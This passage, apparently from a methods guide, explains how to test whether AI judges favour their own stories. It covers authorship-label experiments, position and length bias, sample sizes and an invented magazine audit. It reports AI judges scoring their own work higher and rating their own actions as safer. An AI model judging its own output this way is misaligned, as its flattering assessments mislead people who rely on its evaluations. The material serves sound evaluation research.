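The table below gives each judge's results. The second column is the judge's average blind score for its own selections minus its average blind score for others' selections, with no correction for quality. The next two columns compare its labelled scores with its blind scores for the same selections, and the last column is the difference between those two columns.

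| Judge | Blind self-gap | Change with "own" label | Change with "other" label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
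| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Six raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as someone else's. Claude and DeepSeek only raised scores, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

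These directions are less certain than the label effects. Unlike the blind prompt, the labelled prompts also included a sentence saying that the selector had picked these ingredients as the most useful for a single story. That sentence could have raised or lowered scores under both labels, which may be why Llama's scores fell under both. A better baseline would keep the sentence and leave out only the author.

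The effect was larger for dimensionality (+0.57) and originality (+0.53) than for tellability (+0.32) and coherence (+0.29). Nobody checked these scores against human ratings, but they don't have to be accurate to compare the labels.

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals, which the ten models wrote and an outside model put into a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. As a share of the scale, the effect on the overall score was about 30% as large as the effect on ingredients.

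The drop in feasibility matters for tests that use stories. If an "own" label made a judge rate a story as more original but less coherent, an overall score could hide both changes.

### One bus journey, told by Queneau and by GPT-4

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used labels to compare human and machine authorship. They started with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the anecdote in the same styles, including a sonnet, Cockney dialect and science fiction.

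In each comparison, 556 people and 13 models chose between Queneau's version and GPT-4's. One group of people saw no labels, one saw true labels, and one saw reversed labels, so GPT-4's text was labeled as Queneau's. In a second experiment, 14 models each wrote their own versions, and all 14 compared every version with Queneau's. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI text.

| Who judged | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
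|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models, GPT-4's texts | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, all 14 models' texts | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

People and models both shifted their preferences towards whichever text was labelled as human-written, and the models shifted two and a half times as far. All 13 models shifted more than people did on average.

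The last column combines two effects, because reversing the labels helps one text and hurts the other. Compared with no labels, true labels lowered the rate at which models chose the AI text by 19.6 points, and reversed labels raised it by 14.7. For people, the changes were 7.5 and 6.2 points. These smaller figures are the right comparison for a study that only added labels.

The original labels also differed in prestige. One read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", while the other named Queneau and his translator, which makes the text sound like published literature. Haverals and Martin therefore tried other wordings on the models and found shifts of similar size with "AI-authored" against "Human-authored", and even with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". So prestige probably doesn't explain the models' behaviour. But they didn't try the new wordings on people,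 so some of the 13.7 points could reflect respect for a named author. Prior knowledge of the book doesn't explain the result, since most participants had never heard of it and the result held without those who had.

Judges chose which text better matched the named style, not which was better written, and a passage can be convincing Cockney but poor prose. The experiment shows that labels can change a literary judgment, but the 34.3-point figure can't be applied to judgments of which story is best.

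Such labels don't always change people's ratings. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) asked American readers to rate one of two stories of about 200 words, both by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 4.72 among readers who saw "J. Taylor" as the author, 4.52 among those who saw Claude and 4.37 among those who saw no author line. The differences were not statistically significant. But the label did affect what readers believed about the story. Those who saw the human name guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write, compared with 6 minutes for those who saw Claude's name.

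With 254 readers, the study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. Its published figures put the gain from the human name somewhere between −0.24 and +0.64 points. The two tasks also differed. Haverals and Martin's participants saw a human label and an AI label side by side and had to choose, which makes authorship hard to ignore. Todasco and Cesare's readers saw one label, and 43 of the original 300 couldn't correctly identify it afterwards. (The researchers excluded them.)

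### The same rule, broken by a different author

The models Haverals and Martin tested also explained their choices, and their reasons often changed with the labels. One of the styles was a lipogram, in this case a text written without the letter *e*. GPT-4's attempt contained nine *e*'s, while Wright's translation of Queneau contained none. The models chose GPT-4's text 29% of the time when it had its true label and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human. Some models praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often when it was labeled as human, 18% of the time compared with 39% under its true label.

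Claude Sonnet 4's judgments also changed with the label on questions that no rule could settle. Queneau's science fiction version uses invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". Claude Sonnet 4 praised this vocabulary as world-building when the text had the human label, but complained that the same words distracted from the story when the labels were swapped.

The researchers compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two texts under true and reversed labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. When both explanations mentioned a formal rule, such as a rhyme scheme or a banned letter, the argument supported a different text 30% of the time. Arguments about clarity did so 9% of the time.

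A sensible explanation can't show that a judge ignored a label. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations may only justify a choice that the label had already influenced. The only way to find out whether the label mattered is to have the judge evaluate the same text again with a different label.

### Why "your own" helps and "AI-generated" hurts

The two studies seem to disagree. Telling a judge that it wrote a text raises the score, but telling it that a text is AI-generated lowers the score, even though a model's own work is also AI-generated.

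The results are compatible because the labels set up different comparisons. Chae and colleagues compared "your own selection" with one by "another language model". Both labels attribute the selection to a machine, so only whether that machine is the judge can matter. Haverals and Martin compared an AI author with a human one, and neither label mentioned the judge. A judge that prefers its own work to other models' work, and human work to machine work, would produce both results. Neither experiment shows whether such a judge would prefer its own work to a human's.

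*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested both contrasts on the same material in late 2026. Three models wrote 90 essays and reports, and three judges scored each text out of ten under different file names, such as "Document_from_Claude" or "Document_from_Sergey". The first column of results below shows the extra score a judge gave texts from its own model family under a neutral file name, beyond what the scores of the other judges and writers would predict.

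| Judge | Favour for own family's texts, neutral name | Own family's name minus rival AI names | AI names minus human names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

All three judges preferred human names to AI names. Gemini also clearly preferred its own family's name to its rivals' names, so one judge can show both effects.

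If file names affect all the texts alike, we can combine the last two columns to compare the name of a judge's own model family with a human name. The average for AI names covers the judge's own name and two rival names, so the judge's own name is above that average by two-thirds of the figure in the middle column. For Gemini, this gives −0.13 + 0.10, or about −0.02 from the unrounded figures, so it rated texts about the same under its own name as under a human one. The other two judges rated texts about 0.1 points higher under human names than under their own.

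These effects are much smaller than those in the other two studies. The judges were newer, and a file name is easier to overlook than a sentence stating who wrote the text. A brand name is also less specific than "your own". A file called "Document_from_Claude" could come from any Claude model, so Claude Sonnet 5.5 has no particular reason to think it wrote the document.

The measured effect of a label also depends on whether the judge scores texts or chooses between them. When two texts are nearly equal, a label that changes a score by a tenth of a point can decide which one wins. The same reaction to the label could then shift choices a lot and scores very little.

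### When the label is a real model's name

A label that names a real model also brings in that model's reputation. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025) shows how misleading this can be.

ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. Each model then chose the best of the three posts for every title, first with no author labels, then with true labels, and then with two sets of false labels. Without labels, each model chose its own post between 45% and 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

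True labels had opposite effects on two of the judges. The share of votes Claude gave its own posts rose from 46.7% to 60%, while Gemini's share for its own fell from 45.3% to 11.3%. Gemini gave its own posts 51.4% of its votes when they appeared under Claude's name, and Claude gave its own only 18.5% when they appeared under Gemini's.

A bias among the judges toward Claude's name and against Gemini's would explain the results with true labels more simply than Claude overrating its own writing and Gemini underrating its own. When the true labels appeared, ChatGPT's votes for Claude's posts rose by about 11 points, nearly as much as Claude's votes for its own posts, which rose by 13.3 points. Only the remaining 2 points or so look specific to Claude judging itself.

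Even that remainder is uncertain. The three shares must add up to 100%, so part of Claude's gain came from votes that Gemini's posts lost. The study also had only ten titles and reports no margins of error. Still, the method is right for named labels. It applies the crossed-panel comparison to names instead of writers, subtracting other judges' reaction to a name from the reaction of the judge with that name.

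Invented human names also affect scores. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports a strong bias against Chinese authorship when models judged identical texts. Popov tested four documents he had written himself, and two of three judges scored them about 0.05 points lower under "Chen" than under "Sergey". The third, Gemini, scored "Chen" 0.35 points lower on a book extract but 0.24 points higher on an economics exam answer.

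The effect of the judge's own name was equally inconsistent in that experiment. Labeling a text "Claude" rather than with a rival AI's name lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores by 0.10 on average, but the effect was −0.56 for the book extract, −0.49 for an article about chess, −0.09 for a teaching assignment and +0.75 for the exam answer. Popov collected 152 scores for each document and label, so these differences aren't just random variation between runs.

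Scoring a few stories many times therefore measures the effect of labels precisely for those stories but poorly for stories in general. In the larger experiment with 90 texts, only about 18% of the label-related variation in Claude's scores was consistent across texts, compared with about 63% for the GPT and Gemini judges. When the budget is limited, adding stories is more useful than adding repetitions.

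The effect of a label can also depend on how the judge receives it. When Popov put the file name and the exam answer directly into the prompt, adding Claude's name raised Claude's average score from 3.56 to 4.25. When Claude opened the same text as an uploaded file, adding the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. This was a small check with one document, but it's a good reason to test labels in the same software that will be used for the real judging.

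### A label effect is not blind self-preference

A judge can react strongly to author labels but show little self-preference without them, or the reverse. In Popov's table, GPT-6.1 Sol favoured its own family's texts by 0.34 points under a neutral name, but scored texts only 0.02 points higher under its family's name than under a rival's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own family's texts down by 0.28 points and had no clear reaction to its family's name. Chae and colleagues found no clear average self-preference in blind scores, but a label effect of 0.43.

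The individual judges in the ingredient study don't show a connection either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than others' when blind, yet had the largest label effect. Across the ten judges, the correlation between the blind gap and the label effect is −0.14. This isn't a strong test, because the blind gaps include real differences in quality, but it doesn't support using one measure to predict the other. The medical judges described earlier also kept nearly all of their self-preference when they could see the authors' names.

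Hiding the author's name therefore removes the label effect, which is reason enough to hide names from a leaderboard's judges. The leaderboard may still be unfair, because hiding names doesn't remove any preference a judge has for its own writing when it isn't told who wrote it.

Label effects matter most when the judge can't avoid knowing who wrote the text. When a writing assistant drafts, criticises and revises a story, its own draft is in the conversation, and Chae and colleagues warn that this kind of set-up marks the work as the judge's own by design. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports a similar effect outside writing, with models underestimating the risks of actions they think they have just taken, compared with the same actions attributed to another model.

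### When the judge takes a label as a hint

A person grading stories would wonder why they had been told who the author was. An AI judge may likewise treat "this is your own selection" as a hint about the score the experimenter wants. The label would still change the score, but because the judge was obeying the hint rather than favouring itself.

The drop in feasibility scores is some evidence that judges did not simply read the "own" label as a request to be generous, which should have raised feasibility along with novelty. They may still have been following a subtler hint, such as an expectation that their own ideas would be bold. An experimenter can test for hints by adding a label unrelated to authorship, such as the file name ending in "v2" that Popov included. If an irrelevant label changes the scores as much as an authorship label does, the result has little to do with authorship.

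A judge could also use the label as evidence about quality. If it is unsure how good a story is, and human stories in that setting are usually better, giving the human label some weight will make its guesses more accurate on average. This can be rational, but it is unfair to an individual story that is an exception. It doesn't justify the lipogram verdicts, because the models could have checked the text for the letter *e*.

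### When the judge doubts a false label

The design depends on the judge treating the label as true. A judge that can recognise its own prose may disregard a label that attributes it to another model. This usually won't show up as an interaction between the label and the true source.

Suppose a true "own" label adds 0.30 points, a true "other" label subtracts 0.30, and false labels have half the effect because the judge partly discounts them. The table shows the change from the blind score.

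| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own story | +0.30 | −0.15 | 0.45 |
| Another model's story | +0.15 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Source effect | +0.15 | +0.15 | |

The judge doubts half of the labels it reads, but the label effect is the same in both rows, so the interaction is zero. The doubt reduces the label effect from 0.60 to 0.45 points and produces a *source* effect of 0.15 points. An interaction would appear only if the two labels differed in strength.

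Chae and colleagues found a source effect of no more than 0.02 points, so there is no sign that the judges doubted the false labels. That isn't surprising, because a list of ingredients in somebody else's words gives a judge much less to recognise than a story in the judge's own prose.

An experimenter using real stories should therefore subtract each story's blind score before calculating the source effect, because otherwise a difference in quality would look the same as doubt about the label. It also helps to ask the judge, in a separate conversation with no label, whether it wrote each story. If the label effect is smaller for the stories it identifies correctly, the judge probably doubts the false labels.

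## Planning the test and reporting the result

Analysis choices can change a self-preference estimate several-fold. Awuni and colleagues reran their family-preference analysis in 72 reasonable ways, varying how they treated ties, where the prompts came from and how large the judges were. Every version showed a preference, but the estimates ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 percentage points. Experimenters who pick a version after seeing the results can choose how large an effect to report, so they should make most of these decisions before the judges give any verdicts.

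A sensible order of work is:

1. Write down the definition of self-preference, the standard of comparison and one main measure.
2. Choose the prompts and the writers, and work out how many pairs the test needs.
3. Check that the judge can tell good stories from bad ones.
4. Collect blind verdicts, with every pair in both orders.
5. Calculate the main measure and its margin of error.
6. Run controls for the other explanations, such as guessing, familiar style and authorship labels.
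7. Report the result with the failures, exclusions and secondary measures.

A small pilot before step 3 will catch badly worded questions. Setting some prompts aside also helps. Awuni and colleagues reserved about a third of theirs before the analysis, and the estimate from those prompts (6.2 points) was close to the overall estimate (6.7).

### Checking that the judge can judge

A judge may pass the shuffled-story test described earlier and still overlook whether a story fits its prompt. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also had judges compare each story with its own first sentence, and with a good story written for a different prompt. The judges preferred the full story to its first sentence at least 95% of the time. But when asked which story was "better", they chose the one that fitted the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

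A harder check uses pairs in which people had a clear preference, such as the 2,480 pairs that Fein and colleagues published. Pairs from the same writers as the main test are best, because the judge needs to detect differences of the size found in that test.

The experimenter should check agreement with readers separately for each pair of writers, because overall figures can hide disagreement. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an AI judge chose the story by a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, in 59 of 60 pairs. Readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. In the 40 pairs of stories by OpenAI models, the judge chose the reasoning model every time and readers chose it about 61% of the time, so the judge may just have shared the readers' mild preference and applied it very consistently. In the 20 pairs by DeepSeek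 models, the judge chose the reasoning model 19 times, while readers chose it only 42.9% of the time.

### Position bias, and what ties hide

The direction of position bias varies by judge. The open models in Awuni and colleagues' panel chose the first text 78% of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the texts in 908 pairs. It favoured the second text in 794 of those pairs and the first in one.

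*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* measured reversals on the professionally scored creative-writing pairs. The last column below can be calculated from the other two, because a judge that reverses its choice is right in exactly one of the two orders.

| Judge | Choice changed with the order | Correct, all pairs | Correct, unchanged choices only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |
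| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 59.1% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 63.9% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 58.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |

A judge with stable verdicts is not necessarily accurate. Kimi K2.6 reversed its choices least often, but the choices it kept were right only 57% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed most of its choices, yet the ones it kept were right 72% of the time, though they covered only about 100 pairs, probably the easier ones.

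A reversal rate above 50% can't come from ordinary indecision. If a judge leans towards one story and picks it with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, it will reverse with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. A judge that ignores the stories and picks whichever comes first with probability $q$ will reverse with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is at least one half. The Gemma judge in Awuni and colleagues' panel reversed on 78.8% of pairs, which is what we would expect if it picked by position alone and chose the first text 88% of the time.

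Counting a pair as a tie when the verdict reverses with the order stops position bias from favouring either writer, but it also discards any self-preference on that pair. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with stable verdicts, family preference rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. The larger figure comes from a selected group of pairs, and some judges supply far more of them than others, so it isn't a corrected estimate. A report should give both figures and the reversal rate.

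A judge's probabilities, where available, give more information than its choices alone. Suppose a judge gives its own story a 95% chance of winning when it comes first and 15% when it comes second. It picks the first story both times, so its choices count as a tie, but the average probability for its own story is 55%, which shows a slight lean towards its own work. If the probabilities aren't available, the experimenter can repeat each order several times and use the share of wins instead.

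Instructions meant to remove bias can also produce ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, told judges with increasing force to ignore citations and other signs of authority in factual answers. The bias towards cited answers disappeared, but judges also began to declare ties between answers that people could tell apart, where one had a gap in its reasoning. Judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong, so testing them only on such easy cases would have missed the problem. If an instruction to "ignore style" seems to remove a fiction judge's self-preference, the experimenter should check that the judge can still distinguish a good story from a fairly good one.

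### Scores that hardly move

Scores bunched at the top hide self-preference, as with the perfect scores in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. Counting how often each judge uses each score will reveal the problem, and pairwise choices or rankings avoid it.

A judge can also bunch its scores in the middle or at the bottom. In *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three judges score interactive stories by nine models on a five-point scale.

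| Judge | Average score | Gap between best and worst writer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.97 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.22 | 1.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.58 | 2.28 |

GPT-5.4-mini, the strictest judge, separated the writers least. A half-point bonus would equal 38% of the gap between the scores it gave its best and worst writers, compared with 22% for Gemini. It therefore helps to divide each judge's scores by their spread before comparing self-preference across judges. This doesn't work for a judge with almost no spread, so the plan should include a rule for excluding such judges, set before anyone sees their self-preference.

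According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), some judges scoring a single text favour the score option listed first, and others favour the one listed last. The order of the criteria also affects the scores. The experimenter can list the scale from 1 to 5 in half the requests and from 5 to 1 in the other half, and shuffle the criteria.

### Length, missing verdicts and one influential judge

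Length can matter as much as authorship. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking, slightly more than the average self-preference of 1.22. A crossed panel cancels a preference for length that all the judges share, but judges may have different preferences. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, the final Zephyr judge favored longer stories, and the final OLMo-2 judge favored shorter ones.

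The simplest precaution against length bias is to give every writer the same word limit and drop pairs in which one story is more than, say, 1.25 times as long as the other. The experimenter can also add length to the regression, but should report the result without it as well, because a longer story may really be better, and the adjustment would then remove quality along with bias. The experimenter should also check that every story is complete, because an output limit can cut off a long-winded model's story mid-sentence, and the judge will mark it down for that.

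Refusals and unreadable answers are rarely random. A judge may refuse violent stories, and one rival may write most of them. Counting a refusal as an error is reasonable when measuring accuracy, but in a self-preference test there is no obvious way to count it. The safe approach is to calculate the result twice, first counting every missing verdict as a choice for the rival's story, then as a choice for the judge's own. If 4.5% of verdicts are missing and the judge chose its own story in 55% of the rest, the rate over all pairs lies between 52.5% and 57%.

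One or two judges can drive a pooled result. The average self-effect found by Chae and colleagues disappeared without two judges whose scores barely varied. Recalculating the average with each judge left out in turn shows how much it depends on any one of them. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, the estimate dropped to 3.7 points without Qwen, but stayed between 7.1 and 9.1 when any other judge was removed.

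### How many pairs the test needs

Suppose the stories are equally good, so an impartial judge would choose its own half the time, and the experimenter wants to detect a rate of 55%. The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it's real. The number of independent pairs is about:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} = 784$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and the 0.05 is the shift. Because the shift is squared, detecting a rate of 60% takes 196 pairs, while detecting 52.5% takes 3,136. Ansari and colleagues planned for a rate of 65%, which needed about 114 observations even at 90% power, but a study of that size would usually miss a 5-point effect.

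These must be pairs with usable verdicts. If 40% of verdicts reverse, finding 784 stable pairs means running about 1,307.

Pairs on the same prompt are not independent. A judge may write an unusually good lighthouse story, which then beats every rival's lighthouse story. If there are $m$ pairs per prompt and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

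$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the test needs about 1,490 pairs on 149 prompts. Adding prompts helps more than adding pairs to each prompt, since a thousand pairs on ten prompts would be equivalent to only about 92 independent pairs. In *AMEL* (2026), which tested whether earlier messages sway AI judgments, the same calculation reduced 8,387 observations on 63 items to an effective 870.

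A pilot is usually too small to estimate the correlation precisely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites evidence of this from medical trials, so it's better to plan for a range of correlations. At a correlation of 0.2, the number of pairs needed rises from 1,490 to about 2,200. Reusing one story by the judge against all ten rivals will raise the correlation, and using a new story for each pair will lower it.

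The margin of error has to respect the prompts as well. A common method is the bootstrap:

1. Draw prompts at random from the test, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Keep every pair that belongs to each drawn prompt, and recalculate the result.
3. Repeat a few thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing individual pairs rather than prompts would treat ten related verdicts as ten separate pieces of evidence. Even drawing by prompt gives too narrow a range when there are few prompts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, which uses ten prompts, acknowledges this weakness.

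Testing many judges raises the chance of a false alarm. With eight impartial judges and independent tests, the chance that at least one looks biased at the 5% level is 34%. Holm's correction reduces this risk by using stricter thresholds for the p-values. A judge's p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the judge were impartial. The correction checks whether the smallest p-value is below 0.05/8, then whether the next is below 0.05/7, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), three of 21 tests for self-preference in judging computer code survived this correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and suits a first screening. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, so users can't correct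 only for the tests that look interesting.

Testing at Holm's stricter first threshold for eight judges raises the number of independent pairs each judge needs for 80% power from 784 to about 1,280. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula, which also covers sampling several answers to each question.

### An invented audit

This example, including its models, is invented. A literary magazine wants to use model J to rank short stories by J and three other models, K, L and M. The ranking should reflect the taste of the magazine's three fiction editors. The main measure is therefore how much more often J chooses stories by J than the editors do.

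Each model writes a 500-word story for each of 400 prompts. Pairing every J story with each rival's story for the same prompt would give 1,200 pairs, which is too many for the editors. They instead read one pair per prompt, with the rival chosen at random, and their majority vote decides the winner. J judges the same 400 pairs in both orders, and if it picks a different story when the order is reversed, the pair counts as half a win. All judging is blind.

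The test compares two sets of choices on the same pairs, so the 784-pair formula doesn't apply. If J's choices differ from the editors' on a share $d$ of pairs, detecting an excess of $\delta$ takes about $7.84\,d/\delta^2$ pairs. The magazine expects them to differ on 30% of pairs, so 400 pairs are enough to detect an excess of about 8 percentage points.

J passes the checks. It picks the intact story over a shuffled copy 59 times out of 60, and it agrees with the editors on 44 of 50 pilot pairs where all three made the same choice. Only 3% of its scores are perfect tens. Twelve requests produce no usable verdict at first, but all twelve produce one on the single retry the plan allows.

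All four models then score all 1,600 stories out of ten.

| Judge | J's stories | K's stories | L's stories | M's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| K | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| L | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| M | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

J gives its own stories 7.9 and its rivals' stories 6.7 on average, so its raw self-gap is 1.2 points.

The other three judges give J's stories 7.2 on average, 0.7 less than J does. Part of that gap comes from J's general leniency, which we can measure on its rivals' stories, excluding the scores rivals gave their own. J scores K's stories 0.3 higher than L and M do, L's stories 0.15 higher than K and M do, and M's stories 0.45 higher than K and L do. Subtracting the average, 0.3, from 0.7 leaves a panel estimate of 0.4 points for J's self-preference, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.47 from resampling prompts. Leaving out any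 one of the other judges gives the same estimate, though with real data the results would differ.

The comparison with the editors looks like this:

| | J chose its own story both times | J chose the rival's both times | J's choice changed with the order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors preferred J's story | 150 | 26 | 40 | 216 |
| Editors preferred the rival's | 62 | 82 | 40 | 184 |
| Total | 212 | 108 | 80 | 400 |

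J chose its own stories 63% of the time, counting each reversal as half a win. The editors chose J's stories 54% of the time, so the excess is 9 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 14). On the 320 pairs with stable verdicts, the excess is 11 points. The editors' agreement with one another suggests that their majority is right about 90% of the time. Correcting for their errors puts the true share of pairs in which J's story was better at 55%, and the excess at 8 points.

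The label test comes last. J scores 100 of its own stories and 100 rival stories twice, once with each story labelled as J's own and once with it labelled as another language model's. The "own" label raises a story's score by 0.30 points, whether J or a rival wrote it.

The magazine could fairly write:

> In blind comparisons of 500-word stories, model J chose its own stories 9 percentage points more often than our editors chose them (95% interval 4 to 14). It also scored its own stories 0.4 points higher than three other AI judges' scores would predict. In a separate test, telling J that it had written a story raised the score it gave by a further 0.3 points. We did not test whether J recognises its own work or prefers a style that it also writes in.

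The report could not state that judge J inflates the scores of its own stories by 1.2 points, because the other judges also rated those stories 0.8 points above its rivals'. It also should not add 0.4 and 0.3 to get a total bias of 0.7, because the panel was blind and nobody measured how J would score stories in a panel with labels.

Some of the 0.8 points may also reflect a preference that AI judges share and the editors don't, which counts as unfair for this magazine's purpose. The other AI judges rated J's stories clearly higher, while the editors were almost evenly split. Replacing J with K as the judge would remove J's extra preference for its own stories but might leave them ranked too high. The magazine would have to check K's judgments against the editors' before relying on K.

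### When the measures disagree

Every measure in the invented audit points the same way, but the measures in a real audit may disagree. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own medical answers low scores but high rankings. In the same study, Qwen 3.5 122B scored its own answers 0.64 points higher than the other judges did but ranked them above only 30.2% of rivals. A researcher who chose a measure after seeing the results could describe either model as favouring or underrating its own answers. Ansari and colleagues named the change in rank as their main measure, on which both judges favoured themselves, and published the other two measures beside it.

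A report that finds no self-preference should also state the smallest effect the test could reliably have detected. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends publishing this figure for leaderboards, where many gaps between neighbouring models are too small for the benchmark to detect. If a test could reliably detect only shifts of 10 points or more, a null result does not rule out a 5-point bias.

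### A checklist for reading a claim of self-preference

- **Whose text was it?** Look for verdicts on the judge's own work. Results for its model family, or for machine writing in general, support a different claim.
- **What was the standard?** A raw win rate or score gap has none. If the standard was human, find out which readers, how many read each pair and how well they agreed. If it was other AI judges, the result leaves out any taste they share.
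- **Could the judge do the task?** There should be a competence check on stories, using the same question as the main test.
- **Were the pairs in both orders?** Look for the reversal rate and the treatment of reversed verdicts. A rate above 50% means that position affected the choices.
- **Did the scores have room to vary?** Check for averages near the top of the scale and for judges that use only one or two scores.
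- **Were the stories comparable?** Prompts, word limits and the quality of the rival writers should match, and no writer's stories should be cut short.
- **What is missing?** Count the refusals, unreadable answers, dropped prompts and excluded judges, and see whether the researchers set the rules for them in advance.
- **How many prompts were there?** Thousands of verdicts on ten prompts are weak evidence. The margin of error should come from resampling prompts or an equivalent method.
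- **How many tests did the researchers run?** One biased judge out of twenty, without a correction, is what chance would produce.
- **Does the result depend on one judge?** A pooled average should come with the results for each judge and with each one left out.
- **Did the judge see a label?** An effect of stated authorship doesn't show that the judge favours its own work when blind.
- **Does the evidence support the stated cause?** A claim that the judge recognises itself needs controls for guessing, quality and familiar style.
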